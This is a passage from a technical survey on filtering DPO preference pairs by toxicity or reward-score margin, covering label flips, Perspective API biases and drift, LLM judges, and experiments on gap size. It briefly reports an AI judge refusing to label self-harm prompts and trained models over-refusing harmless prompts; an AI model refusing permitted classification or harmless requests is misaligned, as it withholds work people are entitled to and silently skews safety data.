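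In Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues' simplest example, the reference model gives two responses equal probability, and one is always preferred. DPO's optimum gives the preferred response a probability of 1 even if $\beta$ is very large. They also trained small policies for 18,000 steps on three responses in a fixed order of preference, and DPO converged on the top response at every value of $\beta$ they tried.

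A margin filter moves the data towards this situation because it removes the contradictory labels that keep the optimum finite. Suppose a model learns only to prefer the less toxic response and cannot distinguish borderline pairs from clear ones. Under the assumptions behind the table above, about 5.6% of all pairs are flips and the best-fitting gap is 2.8. After a cut at 0.3, only 0.12% of the remaining pairs are flips and the best-fitting gap rises to 6.7.

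*Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (Fisch, Eisenstein and colleagues, 2024) shows that DPO can have this problem without any filter. A typical dataset has one label per pair, so each preference looks certain even if a second label would have differed. If no response appears in more than one pair and the model can adjust each response's probability separately, the loss keeps falling as the gap widens, for every $\beta$. The best solutions include policies that move nearly all their probability to responses absent from the training data, an extreme case of likelihood displacement. A real model shares its weights across similar pairs, so conflicting labels on those pairs can limit how far the gaps widen. The more the model generalises in this way, the more the filter matters.

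In *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (2026), a large reward gap justifies treating a preference as certain, provided that the rewards are calibrated, meaning that a gap of $g$ corresponds to a preference probability of $\sigma(g)$. A calibrated gap of 5 implies a probability of 99.3%, so rounding it up to 100% changes little. But according to the paper, a gap in rubric scores is only a proxy for a calibrated one. The same applies to a gap in toxicity scores between 0 and 1. High margins also leave far fewer pairs to train on. In the paper's experiments, the number of selected pairs fell from 148,764 at a margin of one point to 1,815 at five.

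In practice, training ends long before the gap becomes infinite. The weight on a pair is $\beta\,\sigma(-u)$, which falls from $0.5\beta$ at a gap of 0 to $0.018\beta$ at a gap of 4. If the gradient is otherwise steady, each further unit of gap takes about 2.7 times as many steps as the one before. Early stopping therefore limits the gap, and *Less is More* calls regularisation or early stopping indispensable for data that the model can separate perfectly. Early stopping limits the gap less if a developer filters the data but keeps the number of training steps, because the model then sees each surviving pair more often. At the 11.8% retention rate that Kumar and colleagues reported, it would see each one about 8.5 times as often.

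Changing the loss can also keep the optimum finite. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues propose identity preference optimisation (IPO), which penalises the squared distance between the implicit reward gap and a fixed target of ½. DPO would reach the same gap if 38% of labels were flipped, so IPO in effect treats every pair as doubtful. Label smoothing, a milder option, trains as though a chosen share of labels were wrong. With a share of 10%, the best-fitting gap for perfectly labelled pairs is 2.2.

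### Why highest-against-lowest pairs need a wider margin

The calculations so far assume the two responses were picked without regard to their scores. The max-min strategy tends to select responses with large errors in opposite directions. Suppose five responses are equally toxic and their scores differ only through normal errors with standard deviation $s$. The expected gap between the highest and lowest score is $2.33s$, or 0.23 if $s=0.1$. In 5% of such sets, the gap exceeds $3.86s$, or 0.39.

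| Five equally toxic responses or two, with $s=0.1$ | Two responses | Five responses, highest against lowest |
|---|---|---|
| Expected gap | 0.11 | 0.23 |
| Gap that error alone exceeds 5% of the time | 0.28 | 0.39 |
| Chance of passing a margin of 0.3 | 3.4% | 21% |

A margin of 0.3 would thus work for random pairs but let through about a fifth of the prompts whose five responses don't differ at all. The labels for these prompts would be random despite the wide score gaps. With 25 responses, the expected gap from error alone is 0.39, so most such prompts would pass. This is probably not a serious problem in Arif and colleagues' toxicity data, where the most toxic responses scored far above what errors of this size would produce, but it is a greater risk with a model whose responses are all mildly toxic.

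Selection also exaggerates gaps that are partly real. Suppose true toxicity varies among a prompt's responses with a standard deviation of 0.1, the same as the error. The highest and lowest of five scores are then 0.33 apart on average, but the true toxicity of those two responses differs by only about 0.16. A pair with this observed gap has a flip rate of 5%. The earlier formula gives 1% because it treats all true gaps as equally likely, which is a poor description of five responses that one model wrote to the same prompt.

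*Less is More* found something similar in responses sampled from a model during training. Pairs with the largest gap under one strong reward model were often ambiguous under another of similar quality. Selection for error would produce this pattern, although two reward models may also disagree because they reward different things. A second scorer provides a direct test because its errors did not affect which pair was chosen. A pipeline could select the extremes with one classifier and apply the margin to another classifier's scores.

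### When the errors are systematic

The case for a margin depends on errors being random. Random flips at the same rate in both directions weaken a preference but never reverse it as long as the rate is below one half. This changes if one direction is more likely than the other. *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026) gives the formula for this case. If response A is truly preferred with probability $\eta$, the recorded labels favour it with probability

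$$q=(1-\varepsilon_0)\eta+\varepsilon_1(1-\eta),$$

where $\varepsilon_0$ is the chance of reversing a preference for A and $\varepsilon_1$ the chance of reversing a preference for B. Suppose A deserves to win 60% of the time, but the classifier reverses 30% of its wins and only 10% of its losses. The labels then favour A just 46% of the time. More data would only make the model more confident in the wrong order.

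A margin offers no protection if the classifier's bias creates the gap. Suppose a classifier adds 0.4 to the score of any response that contains slang, on top of random errors with $s=0.1$. A pair with a harmless slang response marked as rejected and a gap of 0.3 most likely has a true gap of about $-0.1$. Its flip rate is 76%, compared with 1.7% for an unbiased classifier. Two equally harmless responses, one with slang and one without, would pass a margin of 0.3 about 76% of the time, so the filter would keep many pairs that teach the model to avoid slang. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) points out that training should push in the opposite direction from the labels when the flip rate is above one half, as it is for pairs like these.

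The opposite bias makes the filter discard good labels. The invented pair D has a courteous but prejudiced response and a score gap of 0.17, for which the random-error formula gives a flip rate of 11%. If the classifier underrates polite prejudice by 0.4, the true gap is more likely to be around 0.57 and the flip rate about 3 in 100,000, so the label is almost certainly correct despite the small score gap.

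Errors that affect both responses equally cancel in the score gap. A classifier may, for example, add the same amount to both scores because the prompt mentions a sensitive topic. If the two errors have a correlation of 0.5, the error in the gap has a standard deviation of $s$ instead of $s\sqrt2$, and the flip rate at a gap of 0.1 falls from 24% to 16%. Small gaps are then more informative than they would be if the errors were independent, and a margin based only on the accuracy of individual scores is too strict.

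Using several scorers reduces random error but may not reduce bias. *Less is More* combines evidence from different reward sources as though the sources were independent once the true preference is known. Under that assumption, if each of two sources alone gives a label an 80% chance of being right, the two combined give it a 94% chance. If both have the same bias against slang, the second source adds no evidence and the chance stays at 80% at best.

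## How well a toxicity score gap measures a difference in harm

A margin reduces the effect of random scoring errors but can't correct a bias that creates or hides the gap. Audits have found both kinds of bias in toxicity classifiers, most often in Perspective API, which Arif and colleagues used for their margin of 0.3. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, reviewed 241 papers that use or study it. They caution that Perspective's failures are unusually well documented because its developers published so much about it, so the volume of criticism isn't evidence that it is worse than its competitors.

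### What the score stands for

Jigsaw, the Google unit that runs Perspective, counts a comment as toxic if its rudeness, disrespect or unreasonableness would probably drive others out of the conversation. Safety fine-tuning targets a wider range of harm, including polite explanations of how to forge a signature, which are not toxic by this definition. A friendly, harmless reply may also score as toxic if it is full of swear words.

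The score estimates how likely readers are to find a text toxic, not how severe the toxicity is. A mild insult that everyone recognises can therefore score higher than a serious threat that only half of readers notice.

Even as a probability, the score is hard to interpret. As Hartmann and colleagues explain, Jigsaw scaled the scores to a dataset in which half the comments are toxic, a much larger share than in most real text. Suppose a score $p$ is the correct probability of toxicity in that balanced dataset. In text where only a share $b$ is toxic, Bayes' rule changes the probability to

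$$P=\frac{bp}{bp+(1-b)(1-p)}.$$

If 5% of responses are toxic, scores of 0.20 and 0.50 correspond to toxicity probabilities of 1.3% and 5%. Scores of 0.68 and 0.98 correspond to probabilities of 10% and 72%. Both score gaps are 0.30, but the probabilities differ by about 4 percentage points in the first pair and 62 in the second.

Perspective may also miss harm that appears late in a long response. Hartmann and colleagues cite a finding by Talas and Hutchings that Perspective scores only the first 501 characters, or about 80 words of English. If two responses have the same first 501 characters and one later becomes abusive, their score gap would be zero unless the pipeline splits the text and scores each part.

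The score also doesn't reflect the conversation. "I couldn't agree more" is friendly after a cake recipe and hostile after a racist comment, but it gets the same score in both cases. This could matter in data like Wehner and Fritz's, where the model replies to toxic comments, if the scorer receives only the reply.

### How scores vary by date, language and scorer

Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023), in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, showed how much Perspective's scores had drifted. They used RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of about 100,000 web sentences, each split into a prompt and a continuation. Its creators had scored the text before September 2020, and Pozzobon and colleagues scored it again in February 2023. The average prompt score had fallen from 0.29 to 0.19, a drop of 34%. The number of prompts scoring above 0.5 had fallen from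 21,744 to 11,676. (They describe this as a 49% reduction, although the counts give 46%.)

If every score had fallen by 34%, a margin of 0.3 in 2023 would have removed the same pairs as a margin of about 0.45 in 2020. But the scores did not all fall by the same proportion. About 10,000 prompts moved from toxic to non-toxic and 232 moved the other way, so drift can reverse the order of two responses as well as narrow the gap between them.

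Drift distorts the gap more when the two scores in a pair come from different dates. On average, a prompt's 2020 score was 0.10 higher than its 2023 score, so a pipeline that compared archived scores for rejected responses with new scores for chosen ones would have found a gap even between identical texts. Pozzobon and colleagues found a similar problem in HELM, a public benchmark that had stored model scores from different dates. Rescoring the stored outputs moved one OpenAI model from 35th to 23rd place out of 37 in the ranking by share of toxic responses.

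Jigsaw will shut down Perspective after 31 December 2026 and will not offer direct support for moving to another tool, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. A pipeline that switches scorers also needs a new margin. Hartmann and colleagues have released Perspective scores for 5.9 million text snippets from 77 datasets. Researchers can use these to compare a replacement with Perspective on the same text, but not to score a model's new responses.

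Language also affects the scores. Nogara, Pierri and colleagues (2024), in *Toxic Bias*, machine-translated 10,000 German tweets about COVID-19 vaccines into English and scored both versions. The German versions scored higher, with a median difference of 0.085. Italian tweets scored almost the same as their translations. To check whether translation had softened the German, they also translated Italian tweets into German and English, and got similar results.

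A constant bias of 0.085 would cancel out of the score gap when both responses are in German. But the difference between the German and English scores grew with the German score, with a correlation of 0.9. Some of that correlation is automatic, because a tweet whose German score happens to be too high also has a larger difference. Still, about ten times as many tweets passed a threshold of 0.7 in German as in English. German pairs therefore probably have wider gaps than equivalent English pairs, so a fixed margin would keep more of them.

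Other languages can have the opposite problem, with abuse scored too low. Hartmann and colleagues cite a test in which an abusive Hindi word scored 0.10 and the same insult in English scored 0.97. A filter that requires a margin of 0.3 would discard any pair whose rejected response scored 0.10.

Different scorers tend to agree on which texts are more toxic. *The Content Moderator's Dilemma* (Habibi, Hovy and Schwarz, 2024) reports strong positive correlations between Perspective's scores for US political tweets and those from the open-source classifier Detoxify and OpenAI's moderation service. But scorers that agree across a broad sample of tweets can still often disagree about two responses to the same prompt, because those usually differ less.

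For example, suppose two scorers have independent errors of equal size, and their scores have a correlation of 0.8 across all tweets. True differences in toxicity then account for 80% of the variance in each scorer's scores, and errors account for 20%. If the standard deviation of true toxicity among responses to one prompt is only a third as large, the true variance falls to $0.8/9$, or about 0.09, while the error variance stays at 0.20. The correlation drops to $0.09/0.29$, or about 0.31. The two scorers' score gaps between randomly chosen responses to that prompt have the same correlation.

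### Which pairs the filter probably keeps and drops

Habibi and colleagues give examples of how wording affects the score. A tweet that swore at the millions of Americans who voted for what its writer called racism scored 0.96. Another tweet, which contained no swear words, proposed putting gay people, Black people, Mexicans and women who use birth control on an island together and scored 0.57.

If these two tweets formed a preference pair, their score gap of 0.39 would pass a margin of 0.3, and the bigoted tweet would be the chosen response. A winner threshold of 0.5 would reject the pair, but only because the bigoted tweet's score of 0.57 is slightly above it.

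Hostile messages can score high without swear words. Another tweet in the study had none, but it made crude accusations against a religious figure and scored 0.91. But Hartmann and colleagues conclude from earlier audits that Perspective systematically misses implicit hate speech, which readers need background knowledge to recognise. Nogara and colleagues cite a study in which adding well-known antisemitic codes to German messages substantially lowered their scores.

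Audits have also found that Perspective scores harmless text as toxic. Hartmann and colleagues report that it disproportionately flags African-American English and reclaimed slurs, which members of a targeted group use among themselves. They also cite evidence that it labels counterspeech, which argues against hate, as hateful. In Jigsaw's early tests, "I am a gay man" scored as toxic. If a response is rejected only because it is in African-American English, the pair could pass the margin filter and teach the model to avoid the dialect.

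Many of these findings come from older versions of Perspective, and some weaknesses may since have been fixed. More recent evidence still shows problems outside ordinary insults. Hartmann and colleagues cite two studies from 2025. In one, Gervais and colleagues compared Perspective with human judgements of incivility in tweets from the US Congress. Even at the best threshold, Perspective's F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms into one number with 1 as a perfect result, was 0.33. In the other, Perspective detected real-world hate speech poorly but still outperformed academic classifiers.

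Three made-up pairs show what these errors could mean for a margin of 0.3. The scores are also invented.

- **A veiled insult.** A user asks for feedback on a presentation. The chosen response suggests using fewer slides and scores 0.03. The rejected response, "You speak so well for someone from your part of town", scores 0.10. The gap is 0.07, so the filter drops the pair.
- **Harmful advice in polite words.** A user feels better and wonders whether to stop taking a prescribed heart medicine. The chosen response advises asking the doctor first and scores 0.02. The rejected response warmly congratulates the user and recommends stopping today, and scores 0.03. The filter drops this pair too, although it has the most serious harm of the three.
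- **Harmless swearing.** A user's team has won in the last minute. The chosen response, "What a great match!", scores 0.03. The rejected response, "Hell yes, what a damn good match!", scores 0.58. The gap is 0.55, so the filter keeps the pair.

The filtered dataset probably overrepresents open profanity and underrepresents veiled insults, coded hostility and polite but dangerous advice. This is an inference from the classifier's known errors, not a count of discarded pairs. Developers could test it by asking people to rate a random sample of the pairs their filter removed. The effect would be smaller if nearly all the rejected responses contained open abuse, because there would be few subtle pairs to remove.

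Filtering by toxicity may also change the mix of topics. Habibi and colleagues removed every tweet with a toxicity score above 0.8, about 3% of their sample. This changed the overall content about as much as removing four of 67 topics at random, which deleted about 6% of the tweets. Discussions of racism and the Black Lives Matter movement were among those most affected. A margin filter instead keeps pairs whose rejected response has a high score, so it may overrepresent topics that people often discuss in angry language.

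### When a judge scores each response separately

A language model judge can read the prompt as well as the response, but it may interpret the prompt differently each time, so the score gap can partly reflect a change of interpretation. Lyu and Rahmani studied this problem in *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations* (2026) by labelling the same pairs in two ways, both using Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct.

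The first method used the same interpretation of each prompt for both responses. The model recorded features of the prompt, such as its topic and whether the user wanted step-by-step instructions. Eight written rules then assigned each response one of five verdicts, based on this record and the response's own features. From best to worst, the verdicts were helpful compliance, justified refusal, partial compliance, unjustified refusal and harmful compliance. In the second method, the model judged each response separately, using short descriptions of the same rules.

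The two methods ordered 93 of 443 pairs (21%) differently. In 295 pairs, the separate judge called one response helpful compliance and the other a justified refusal. These verdicts contradict each other because, under the written rules, a refusal is justified only if the request should not get a full answer.

The choice of method had an even larger effect on the gaps. The two verdicts were only one rank apart in 299 pairs with separate judging, but in only two pairs with a shared interpretation. A filter that required a difference of more than one rank would therefore keep 144 pairs with separate judging and 441 with a shared interpretation, although the responses and the language model were the same. Lyu and Rahmani did not apply such a filter, and these ranks are ordered categories, not toxicity scores.

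They then used DPO to train Gemma-4-12B-it on each set of labels, with five runs per set. The models trained on the separate judge's labels refused 45.6% of harmless prompts that resembled unsafe ones, compared with 40.5% for the models trained on shared-interpretation labels. The 95% interval for the difference was 4.7 to 5.5 percentage points. Both groups of models refused about 85% of toxic prompts, with no detectable difference.

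The extra refusals are hard to explain from the labels. If the separate judge correctly recognised refusals, roughly 80 of the 93 reversals changed the preferred response from a refusal to an answer. These reversals should have taught the model to refuse less, but it refused harmless prompts more often. The experiment shows that the labelling method can change the model's behaviour, but not why it did so here.

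The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of judging responses separately, because one method applies explicit rules and the other relies on the model's verdict. The shared-interpretation labels aren't necessarily better, either. A shared interpretation makes the two verdicts consistent, but a mistake in it affects both. Lyu and Rahmani compared the prompt features the model recorded with the majority view of six human raters. On 182 prompts, the model found 43 requests for step-by-step instructions that the majority did not. On a sensitive topic, this error can cause the rules to label a helpful answer "harmful compliance".

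### Can stronger or combined judges fix the bias?

One reply to these criticisms is that pipelines should replace toxicity classifiers with safety judges such as Llama Guard. Developers can give these judges a written policy that covers harmful advice as well as rude language. Hartmann and colleagues consider this an improvement, but point out that whoever writes the policy then decides what counts as harm.

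Newer judges seem to reduce some errors. In Kumar and colleagues' check, GPT-4o-mini matched human labels more closely than Llama-Guard-2 did, but nearly all its errors were unsafe responses that it labelled safe. It's unclear from the check whether the harm in those responses was subtle.

A stronger model may also decline to judge the material. In a separate test by Lyu and Rahmani, Llama-3.3-70B failed to return usable labels for eight of 200 prompts. All eight were among the 22 harmful prompts about self-harm, and the model refused or offered support instead of classifying them. The failure rate was therefore 4% overall but 36% for harmful prompts about self-harm. A pipeline that discards pairs without valid labels can lose this material before it calculates any score gap.

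A judge's consistency across repeated runs is a poor test of its accuracy. Lyu and Rahmani cite a study by Norman and colleagues in which two judges had test-retest reliability above 0.95 but were still severely biased by the order of the responses. They also cite Schwinn and colleagues' finding that judges can perform close to chance on responses to adversarial prompts, which try to make a model misbehave.

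Using several judges doesn't remove a bias they share. Perspective and Detoxify probably share a bias against swearing, because Detoxify was trained on Jigsaw's public toxicity data. Detoxify's documentation warns that it scores profanity as toxic "regardless of the tone or the intent of the author".

Combining a toxicity classifier with a policy-based judge offers more independent information. Suppose a pipeline averages the toxicity gap with a second gap based on the judge's verdicts, where safe counts as 0 and unsafe as 1. If the judge considers the medicine advice unsafe and every other response in the three invented pairs safe, the results change for two pairs:

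| Invented pair | Toxicity gap | Judge gap | Average gap | Result at a margin of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Veiled insult | 0.07 | 0 | 0.035 | drop |
| Harmful medical advice | 0.01 | 1 | 0.505 | keep |
| Harmless swearing | 0.55 | 0 | 0.275 | drop |

Averaging the two scorers' gaps keeps the dangerous medical advice and drops the harmless swearing, but it still drops the veiled insult. The swearing pair would pass if its toxicity gap were 0.80, since the average would then be 0.40. A rule that kept a pair when either gap was wide enough would also keep the medical advice, but it would keep the swearing pair at any toxicity gap above 0.3.

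## Experiments comparing large-gap and small-gap pairs on general instruction data

Most experiments that compare large-gap and small-gap pairs use general instruction data and measure how helpful the trained model's answers are, with little or no testing of safety. In most of those that use external score gaps, training on large-gap pairs produces a better model than training on the same number of small-gap pairs. Results for implicit reward gaps are mixed, with different studies getting their best results from the smallest gaps, the largest gaps and those in the middle.

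Nearly all of these experiments use AlpacaEval, a benchmark of 805 questions. A judge model compares the trained model's answers with those of a reference model, and the win rate is the share of comparisons the trained model wins. The length-controlled win rate corrects for judges' tendency to favour long answers. Win rates from different studies aren't comparable, because the judges and training settings differ. For example, DPO on all of UltraFeedback gives Llama-3-8B a length-controlled win rate of 9.4% in the experiments of Pang and colleagues and 17.3% in *Less is More*.

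### Small rating gaps and exact ties

Pang and colleagues divided UltraFeedback pairs into three groups by the gap between the two responses' ratings. They drew 5,000 pairs from each group and trained Llama-3-8B on each sample with DPO. Both win rates fell as the gaps shrank. The samples were the same size, so the amount of data can't explain the difference.

The training curves followed the same order. The loss fell more slowly on small-gap pairs, and the implicit reward gap stayed narrower. Pang and colleagues suggest likelihood displacement as the reason, but wrong labels would also make pairs hard to fit. The experiment can't separate the two explanations because nobody relabelled the small-gap pairs.

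Their experiment with exact ties used pairs with no gap, so the labels were arbitrary. Training on 2,000 ties between good responses lowered Llama-3-8B's raw win rate from 10.2% to 6.3%, and training on 2,000 ties between poor responses lowered it to 7.6%. Mistral-7B's win rate rose from 1.2% to 2.4% and 1.9%, respectively. The standard errors before training were about 1 point for Llama and 0.4 for Mistral, so the larger Llama drop is probably real, but the Mistral gains are less certain.

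These ties are also relevant to the winner threshold, which makes sense only if the absolute quality of the chosen response matters. Llama did slightly better with the poor responses and Mistral with the good ones, so the results don't clearly support a threshold. A threshold could still matter for toxicity, however, because a harmful answer differs from a merely poor answer to an ordinary question.

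### Pairs whose labels contradict the scorer

*Less is More* includes a wider comparison, with random subsets as a size-matched control. It used three datasets: Reddit posts with summaries (TL;DR), HH-RLHF and UltraFeedback. A reward model from the company Skywork supplied the external gaps. For the implicit gaps, the experimenters trained Llama-3.2-3B on 2,000 random pairs from the dataset and compared its probabilities before and after. They then trained the same base model on 2,000 pairs selected in different ways, and GPT-4 judged the results:

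| Training pairs | TL;DR | HH-RLHF | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 46.50% | 84.25% | 82.86% |
| Largest external gaps | 66.25% | 82.25% | 91.18% |
| External gaps nearest zero | 42.00% | 76.50% | 73.29% |
| Most negative external gaps | 22.00% | 69.75% | 25.84% |
| Largest implicit gaps | 30.75% | 92.25% | 89.81% |
| Implicit gaps nearest zero | 43.00% | 81.25% | 77.14% |
| Most negative implicit gaps | 19.75% | 32.00% | 37.02% |
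| Both gaps large | 83.25% | 90.25% | 91.68% |
| Full dataset | 36.75% | 92.00% | 80.99% |

Training on pairs with external gaps near zero gave worse results than training on random pairs on all three datasets. TL;DR and HH-RLHF each had 400 test prompts, which gives a standard error of roughly 3 points for a difference, so the 4.5-point shortfall on TL;DR could be due to chance. The shortfalls of 7.8 points on HH-RLHF and 9.6 points on UltraFeedback are more convincing.

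The evidence for keeping only pairs with large external gaps is weakest on HH-RLHF, the only one of the three datasets that includes safety data. Training on the pairs with the largest gaps worked about as well there as training on random pairs, and scored almost 10 points lower than training on the full dataset. *Less is More* attributes this to the reward model, which may be unreliable on kinds of conversation it rarely saw in training. Any margin filter whose classifier doesn't suit its data would have the same problem.

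A negative external gap means that the reward model prefers the response marked as rejected. On UltraFeedback, training on pairs with negative gaps led to a win rate of 26%, compared with 73% for pairs with gaps near zero. The full dataset contains both kinds, so some of the advantage of large-gap subsets over the full dataset must come from dropping labels that the reward model contradicts. A safety pipeline whose classifier assigns the labels has no negative gaps under that classifier, so it should benefit less from a margin than these comparisons suggest, unless it computes the gap with a second scorer.

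Djuhera and colleagues found in their audit that contradicted labels are common in public data. They also built a mixture from all five audited datasets, leaving out noisy and redundant pairs, and it outperformed the best single dataset despite being about 30% smaller. They selected pairs by task and prompt quality as well as by reward, so the result is only weak evidence of what filtering by margin alone would achieve.

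In a second set of experiments, *Less is More* kept about 6,000 pairs, or 10% of the data, and trained two versions of Llama-3-8B. The base version had only basic instruction training, while the Instruct version is Meta's finished assistant. One dataset was UltraFeedback. The other, Llama-UltraFeedback, resembles a safety pipeline more closely, because one model wrote five responses to each prompt and a ranking model picked the best and worst. The Skywork reward model then served as a second scorer for the gap. The length-controlled win rates were:

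| Training pairs | UltraFeedback, base | UltraFeedback, Instruct | Llama-UltraFeedback, base | Llama-UltraFeedback, Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random 10% | 12.33% | 22.74% | 11.58% | 31.51% |
| Largest external gaps, 10% | 16.61% | 26.28% | 21.11% | 35.10% |
| Largest implicit gaps, 10% | 19.33% | 29.71% | 18.88% | 33.71% |
| Both gaps large, 10% | 19.53% | 30.03% | 21.67% | 36.36% |
| Full dataset | 17.32% | 28.64% | 19.92% | 32.31% |

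Selecting by external gap beat random selection every time, by 3.5 to 9.5 points. It beat the full dataset only on Llama-UltraFeedback, by 1.2 and 2.8 points. These results are encouraging for a pipeline that samples its own responses and checks the gap with a second scorer. But keeping only the top 10% of pairs is much stricter than dropping near-ties, and training on the clearest pairs can work well even if the pairs just above a margin add little.

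*Less is More* also tested selection when the model generates new responses between rounds of training. Each round started with 20,000 prompts, and the filtered version kept 5,000 pairs. After three rounds, filtering raised the length-controlled win rate from 29.0% to 32.3% for the base model and from 44.5% to 48.5% for the Instruct model, although the filtered base model was slightly behind the unfiltered one after the first round. This experiment selected pairs by both gaps and had no control trained on randomly chosen pairs, so the smaller number of updates may account for part of the gain.

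### Why the widest gap isn't the best

*Finding the Sweet Spot* increased the number of responses per prompt from 5 to 200 to test whether the max-min strategy improves with more samples, as it would if larger gaps were always better. Performance fluctuated or fell for most of the four models (base and Instruct versions of Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B).

For each prompt, the experimenters then calculated the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of the 200 rewards ($\sigma$ is not the logistic function here). They chose the responses with rewards closest to $\mu-2\sigma$, $\mu-\sigma$, $\mu$, $\mu+\sigma$ and $\mu+2\sigma$, plus those with the lowest and highest rewards. These seven positions give 21 possible pairs, so they built 21 datasets and trained each of the four models on every one.

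Pairing a chosen response at $\mu+2\sigma$ with a rejected one at $\mu-2\sigma$ worked best in most cases. It gave Llama-3-8B-Instruct a length-controlled win rate of 48.2%, about 3 points more than the max-min strategy. If the rewards are normally distributed, the highest and lowest of 200 responses are about $5.5\sigma$ apart on average, so a gap of $4\sigma$ worked better than a wider one.

Pairs with small gaps did much worse. Training the same model on pairs with a chosen response at $\mu+2\sigma$ and a rejected one at $\mu+\sigma$ gave a win rate of 34.6%. All the datasets used the same prompts, so the comparison tests how to pair responses without any effect from lost prompts. It only partly tests a margin filter, which discards the prompt as well as the responses.

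Narrowing the gap this way also changed the rejected response from one of the worst to one of the better ones, so some of the 13.5-point drop may come from the model learning to avoid fairly good answers. But none of the 84 trained models did worse than its starting point, so the small-gap pairs were still useful compared with no preference training.

The paper suggests that overfitting explains the max-min result, because those pairs had the lowest training loss but not the best win rate. Scoring errors could also contribute, because the max-min strategy tends to select them. The experiment didn't test either explanation directly.

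The recommended pipeline takes the worst of five random responses as the rejected one and the best of all the samples as the chosen one. *Finding the Sweet Spot* treats the worst of five as a stand-in for $\mu-2\sigma$, but under a normal distribution it averages only $\mu-1.16\sigma$. The exact position of the rejected response may therefore matter less than avoiding the extreme. With 400 samples, this method reached 49.1%, while the max-min strategy reached 42.0%. However, 49.1% is only 0.9 points above the 48.2% that Meng and colleagues had reported for max-min with five samples.

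### The case for small implicit gaps

*Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* reports gains from the opposite approach. It computes an implicit reward gap for every pair using a preference-trained Llama-3 model and its earlier version, then trains a different model on the 10% of pairs with the smallest gaps. The datasets were UltraFeedback, Skywork's preference data, an RLHFlow collection and SHP, which contains 385,000 human preferences.

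The experimenters trained an 8B language model on each subset with DPO and measured its AlpacaEval win rate. They also trained a small reward model on each subset and tested it on RewardBench, which measures how often a reward model scores the better of two responses higher. The safety part of RewardBench is relevant here, although it tests whether a model can recognise safe responses, not whether it tends to write them.

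| Dataset | Win rate: random 10% | Win rate: smallest gaps | Win rate: full | Safety accuracy: random 10% | Safety accuracy: smallest gaps | Safety accuracy: full |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHP | 16.58% | 17.92% | 17.84% | 77.0% | 80.6% | 79.1% |
| Skywork | 19.60% | 20.56% | 18.13% | 77.8% | 84.5% | 80.1% |
| UltraFeedback | 17.53% | 18.41% | 18.44% | 73.8% | 76.3% | 74.2% |
| RLHFlow | 18.57% | 19.85% | 18.74% | 79.1% | 82.2% | 80.8% |

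The small-gap subsets' length-controlled win rates exceed those of the random subsets by 0.9 to 1.3 points. Standard errors at this level are around 1.3 points, so no single difference is convincing, though all four are positive. The safety results are stronger, with gains of 2.5 to 6.6 points over random and a higher score than the full dataset every time. On Skywork, reasoning accuracy fell to 61%, from 84% with the full dataset. On RewardBench as a whole, the small-gap subset beat the full dataset only on SHP.

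The theoretical argument for the method is that pairs with small gaps produce larger gradients, because DPO gives a pair less weight as its implicit reward gap grows. This argument applies to gaps computed with the model being trained, but the experiment uses gaps computed with the model that selects the data. If training starts from the reference model, the trained model's gaps are all zero at first, so DPO weights every pair equally.

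Because the ranking uses the signed value, it also selects negative gaps first, even though the paper calls them undesirable and assumes they are absent from well-aligned data. Its tests of different subset sizes suggest that training on the pairs with the most negative gaps does harm. On SHP, the smallest 5% of gaps gave an overall RewardBench accuracy of 62.8%, compared with 70.6% for the smallest 10%. The smaller subset still had about 19,000 pairs, three times as many as the 10% subset of UltraFeedback, which reached 73.3%. A shortage of data is therefore unlikely to explain the lower accuracy, and a concentration of wrong labels is more plausible.

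### Pairs that are too difficult for the model

Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) argue in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment* that pairs can be too difficult for a model's capacity and that training on them makes the model worse. If so, a larger model could benefit from pairs that harm a smaller one. Their method, SelectiveDPO, removes the pairs with the highest DPO loss, measured with a model that hasn't trained on them. A high loss means a small or negative implicit gap, so SelectiveDPO removes the pairs that the previous method keeps.

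Independent tests of SelectiveDPO have had mixed results. Pang and colleagues compared it with ordinary DPO on several models trained with UltraFeedback prompts:

| Model | DPO, length-controlled | SelectiveDPO, length-controlled | DPO, raw | SelectiveDPO, raw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 9.37% | 8.85% | 16.77% | 30.43% |
| Mistral-7B | 5.14% | 3.91% | 4.72% | 5.47% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 2.38% | 3.12% | 3.60% | 5.59% |
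| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 19.53% | 3.25% | 20.25% | 1.12% |

On Llama-3-8B, the raw win rate almost doubled while the length-controlled rate fell slightly, which suggests that much of the gain came from longer answers. The collapse on the Instruct model seems more likely to be due to unsuitable training settings than to the removal of difficult pairs. SelectiveDPO also presents the remaining pairs from easy to difficult, so none of these results shows the effect of removal alone. In the small-gap study's experiments with 10% subsets, SelectiveDPO's length-controlled win rate equalled that of random selection on SHP and was 0.5 to 2.1 points lower on the other datasets.

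Some results from *Less is More* fit the idea that larger models handle difficult data better. Compared with training on the full dataset, training on the 10% of pairs selected by both gaps raised the length-controlled win rate by 6.5 points for the 7B Qwen-2.5 model but by only 0.2 points for the 14B model. This evidence is weak because it covers only two sizes of one model, and the test didn't measure how the discarded pairs affected each model.

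### Whether a good pair is good for every model

A pair's value may depend on more than model size. In *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured this value by influence. A pair has positive influence if updating the model on it would also lower the loss on separate validation pairs. They computed the influence of 5,000 UltraFeedback pairs on two small models, divided the pairs into thirds and continued training on each third.

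Training on the third of pairs with the lowest influence made the models worse at separating chosen from rejected responses in new pairs. The highest third helped at first but then led to overfitting, as some implicit gaps became very wide while many others narrowed. The middle third gave steady improvement. Zhang and colleagues explain that the validation labels are imperfect, so a pair that matches them extremely well isn't necessarily the most useful.

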